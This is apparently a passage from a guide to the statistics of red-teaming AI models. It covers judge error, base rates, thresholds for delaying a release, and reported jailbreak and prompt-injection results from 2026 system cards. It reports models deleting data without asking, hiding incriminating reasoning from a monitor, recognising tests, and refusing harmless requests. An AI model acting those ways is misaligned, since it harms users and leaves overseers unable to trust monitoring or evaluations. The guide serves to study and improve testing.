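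SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how useful such a find can be. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested an early variant of OpenAI's model with its biological filters switched off, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse. The variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, although earlier models tested this way had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request, and released the model 18 days after SecureBio's preliminary report. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only those variants would have missed the weakness.

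To claim that the assistant leaks in 0.1% of conversations, the company needs a random sample from a defined set of conversations. It also has to state how many attempts each conversation got, correct for the judge's errors and give an interval for the rate. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can't be used to estimate this rate. OpenAI cautions in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it built its main safety benchmarks around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

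A finite test cannot rule out every remaining serious failure. The company can make a narrower claim, for example that a particular attacker succeeds in fewer than 0.03% of attempts. It should also show that its search rediscovers known failures and that its judge flags them. OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

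An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence if the attacker is known to be effective. In a test against GPT-5.1, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A failure by GPT-Red against a newer model would therefore be more reassuring than a failure by an attacker that rarely succeeds, although a different attacker might still succeed.

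### When to act on an unconfirmed find

A company can have good reason to delay a release over a find that is probably false. Let p be the probability that the find is real. Acting on a false find has a cost F, such as a week's delay. Ignoring a real one has a cost M, which is the harm it causes minus whatever the company saved by not acting. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of ignoring the find is p × M. Acting is better when

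p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for delaying release is a 1/51 chance of a real leak, or about 2%. In the first cooking example, only 9% of the 110 flagged answers were real leaks, but that is well above the threshold, so even one of those flags could justify a delay. The success rate calculated from the same flags was eleven times too high to publish.

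The company can often do better by checking the find first. Suppose a false alarm costs $10,000, a miss costs $500,000, and the find has a 9% chance of being real. An expert charges $200 to examine it and never confirms a false find, but may overlook a real one.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the find | $45,000 |
| Delay the release immediately | $9,100 |
| Ask an expert who overlooks 5% of real leaks | $2,450 |
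| Ask an expert who overlooks 20% of real leaks | $9,200 |

The better expert is easily worth the fee. The other expert isn't, because a finding they reject still has a 1.9% chance of being real, which is almost exactly the threshold for acting on it anyway.

Less expensive actions have lower thresholds. If switching off baking advice for a week costs $500, the company should do so for any find with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds of response. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

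Several weak finds together can also justify a delay. If each of 20 finds has an independent 1% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 18%. But if all 20 depend on the same doubtful judgment by one judge, that chance may be little more than 1%.

The hardest number to estimate is how bad a miss would be, especially for harms such as help with a biological weapon. A team can try a range of values. If a miss is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting lies between 0.5% and 4.8%. A find with a 9% chance of being real justifies action anywhere in that range. If the chance is 2%, the answer depends on the ratio, so the company should check whether the find is real or estimate the ratio more carefully.

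### The cost of needless refusals

A false alarm can keep costing the company money after the delay ends. If the company responds by training the assistant to refuse more questions, the assistant will refuse some customers' harmless questions about cooking dinner.

Suppose the patch makes the assistant needlessly refuse an extra 0.1% of a million daily questions, and each refusal costs the company 10 cents. The refusals then cost $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. They happen whether or not the find was real, so they add $36,500 to the cost of a false alarm and take the same amount off the cost of a miss. Over one year, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2% to about 9%. A find with a 9% chance of being real would still justify a short delay for checking, but would no longer clearly justify the patch.

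Developers deliberately accept some interference with harmless use. Anthropic gave the filters on Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those on earlier models, so they are more likely to catch harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

The GPT-6 Astra card gives biology results from OpenAI's own test and SecureBio's BioTIER test. The percentages here are calculated from the published scores.

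| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the most severe requests (OpenAI) | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests refused (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Requests that should be refused but weren't (SecureBio) | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused (SecureBio) | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is severe and the rest are harmless. On OpenAI's figures, a million requests would then produce about five or six fewer unsafe answers and 11,000 more needless refusals, or roughly 2,000 needless refusals for each unsafe answer prevented. That ratio may be acceptable when the risk is a biological weapon, but it would be far too high for a trivial harm. The test requests are probably harder than ordinary ones, so the real ratio could be quite different.

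Readers can't tell from the attack success rate alone whether a model recognises attacks or refuses too much. OpenAI cautions that some of the smaller GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. But a model can be safer without refusing more. Across its wider set of safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones.

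### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the company has $10,000 for red-teaming. It sets aside $1,000 so that people can label 500 randomly chosen answers that the judge didn't flag. The other $9,000 pays for:

- queries, at 2 cents each including the judge
- human labels for flagged answers, at $2 each
- expert reviews, at $50 for each leak that a labeller confirms, to find the cause and decide how serious it is

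The judge has a recall of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 1%, and the labellers make no mistakes. The company wants as many expert-reviewed leaks as possible. It should therefore run only as many queries as it can afford to follow up, because a flag that nobody reads is wasted. The average cost of each reviewed leak is

0.02 / (recall × base rate) + 2 / precision + 50

The best division of the $9,000 changes a great deal with the base rate.

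| Base rate | Queries | Labels for flagged answers | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $18 for 890 | $360 for 180 | $8,620 for 172 |
| 0.1% | $1,990 for 99,500 | $2,180 for 1,090 | $4,830 for 97 |
| 0.001% | $4,440 for 222,000 | $4,450 for 2,220 | $110 for 2 |

When a fifth of the answers are leaks, finding them costs almost nothing and nearly all the money goes to experts. But many of the 172 leaks would have the same cause, so after the first 20 or so reviews, the company should probably fix what it has found and save the rest of the money for testing the repaired assistant.

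With one leak in 100,000 answers, half of the $9,000 budget pays for queries and nearly all the rest pays people to read false flags. A second judge that costs 2 cents per flagged answer, keeps 90% of the real leaks and removes 95% of the false flags would raise the average number of leaks found from 2.2 to 3.6 on the same budget. This assumes the two judges' errors are independent.

The company won't know the base rate, so it could first spend $200 on 10,000 queries. About 2,000 flags would suggest that leaks are common. The two lower base rates would produce about 110 and 100 flags, which are too close to tell apart by count. Having people read those flags would cost about $220 more and should reveal about ten leaks at the higher of these two rates and none at the lower.

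A plan that finds the most leaks may be a poor way to measure their rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the company would confirm about 97 leaks in 99,500 answers. If people read 500 of the unflagged answers and found them all harmless, up to 0.6% of the unflagged answers, or about 590, could still be leaks. The company would be certain that the assistant leaks, but the true rate could be as much as seven times the confirmed one.

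To publish a rate, the company could move $4,000 from expert reviews to 2,000 more labels for unflagged answers. If none of those were harmful either, the limit on missed leaks would fall from about 590 to 120. Moving the money would leave enough for only 17 expert reviews.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested their models and what safeguards they added. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is unusually detailed. In one test, OpenAI ran a fixed set of attacks, written by GPT-Red and other attackers, on the models without their production safeguards. It reported the share of attacks the models refused, with 95% intervals.

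| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4 to 13.5) | 98.2% (96.8 to 99.5) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2 to 53.3) | 98.3% (96.9 to 99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) |

The results table doesn't give the number of prompts, but the width of the intervals suggests roughly 350 to 400 in each category. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This is a good precaution, since otherwise the results might only show that Astra had learned to recognise one attacker's style.

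The comparison between the two models favors Astra because OpenAI told the attackers to break earlier GPT models. Two equally robust models might each fail on a tenth of all prompts, independently of each other. If a team collects only prompts that break the older model, that model will fail on all of them and the newer one on about a tenth. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts were designed this way and calls the earlier models' low scores expected. Astra may well be far more robust, but this table probably exaggerates the improvement.

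The intervals reflect how much the result might change with other prompts, but not the judge's errors. The description of the test gives no error rate for the judge and doesn't mention whether people checked its verdicts. If the judge caught only 60% of unsafe answers and raised no false alarms, Astra's failure rate on cybersecurity attacks would be 14%, which is above the published interval of 5.6% to 11.6%.

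OpenAI reports the number of attempts more clearly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 curated attacks and estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 8.5% would rise to about 45% within 100 attempts, but it would hardly rise if the same few scenarios accounted for all the successes. The card's chart also gives results for one and ten attempts, which helps readers distinguish between these cases.

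An earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, gave more detail. According to VentureBeat, it reported prompt injection success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance per attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded 98% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

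Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on Fable for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Any report of a success rate in those areas therefore needs to identify the version tested. An earlier card reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. That result supports a ranking, but a company deciding whether to use the model would also need the attack success rate and the number of attempts.

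OpenAI reports the size of its automated search for universal jailbreaks in computing time instead of attempts. One measured part used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the target's computing. That would be 720 million attempts at one GPU-second each, or 200,000 at one GPU-hour each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) had reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The search on Astra wasn't necessarily weaker, because its figure leaves out part of the work and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same computing.

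The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The card doesn't report how many jailbreaks were found or how many attempts each one took. It explains that the attackers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for an outsider.

Four private companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do more of what the policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability to complete the task. For cybersecurity, that meant testing whether the jailbroken model could still exploit software flaws in a benchmark. This test produces few false alarms, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but it can miss a jailbreak that gives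 an attacker substantial help without producing a complete exploit. The card doesn't give the number of attempts or the hours spent testing.

Companies and outside testers can disagree about whether a finding is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. OpenAI was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make such disputes easier to settle.

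The Astra card gives full counts for some results, including a test in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to look for actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Its monitor flagged 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI identified these actions by judging the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious actions but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have taken such actions equally often.

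A clean result can also mislead because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found signs of such recognition in 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on how much the model reasoned. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

A good result also may not carry over to the next version. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted what they refuse. A company that updates its assistant should therefore repeat at least the attacks that worked before.

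### What to require of a red-teaming report

- The written rule for what counts as harm, with a few borderline examples
- The exact model version and which safeguards were switched on
- Where the attacks came from, and whether the team chose them because they had broken an older model
- The number of requests, the number of attempts at each, and the success rate at several numbers of attempts
- The judge's recall and false positive rate on answers from this search, with the number of human labels behind each
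- How many finds people read, how many they confirmed and how many remain disputed
- An interval that includes the judge's errors as well as sampling error
- How often the model refuses harmless requests, before and after any fix
- For a claim that the search found nothing, how many known failures it could rediscover
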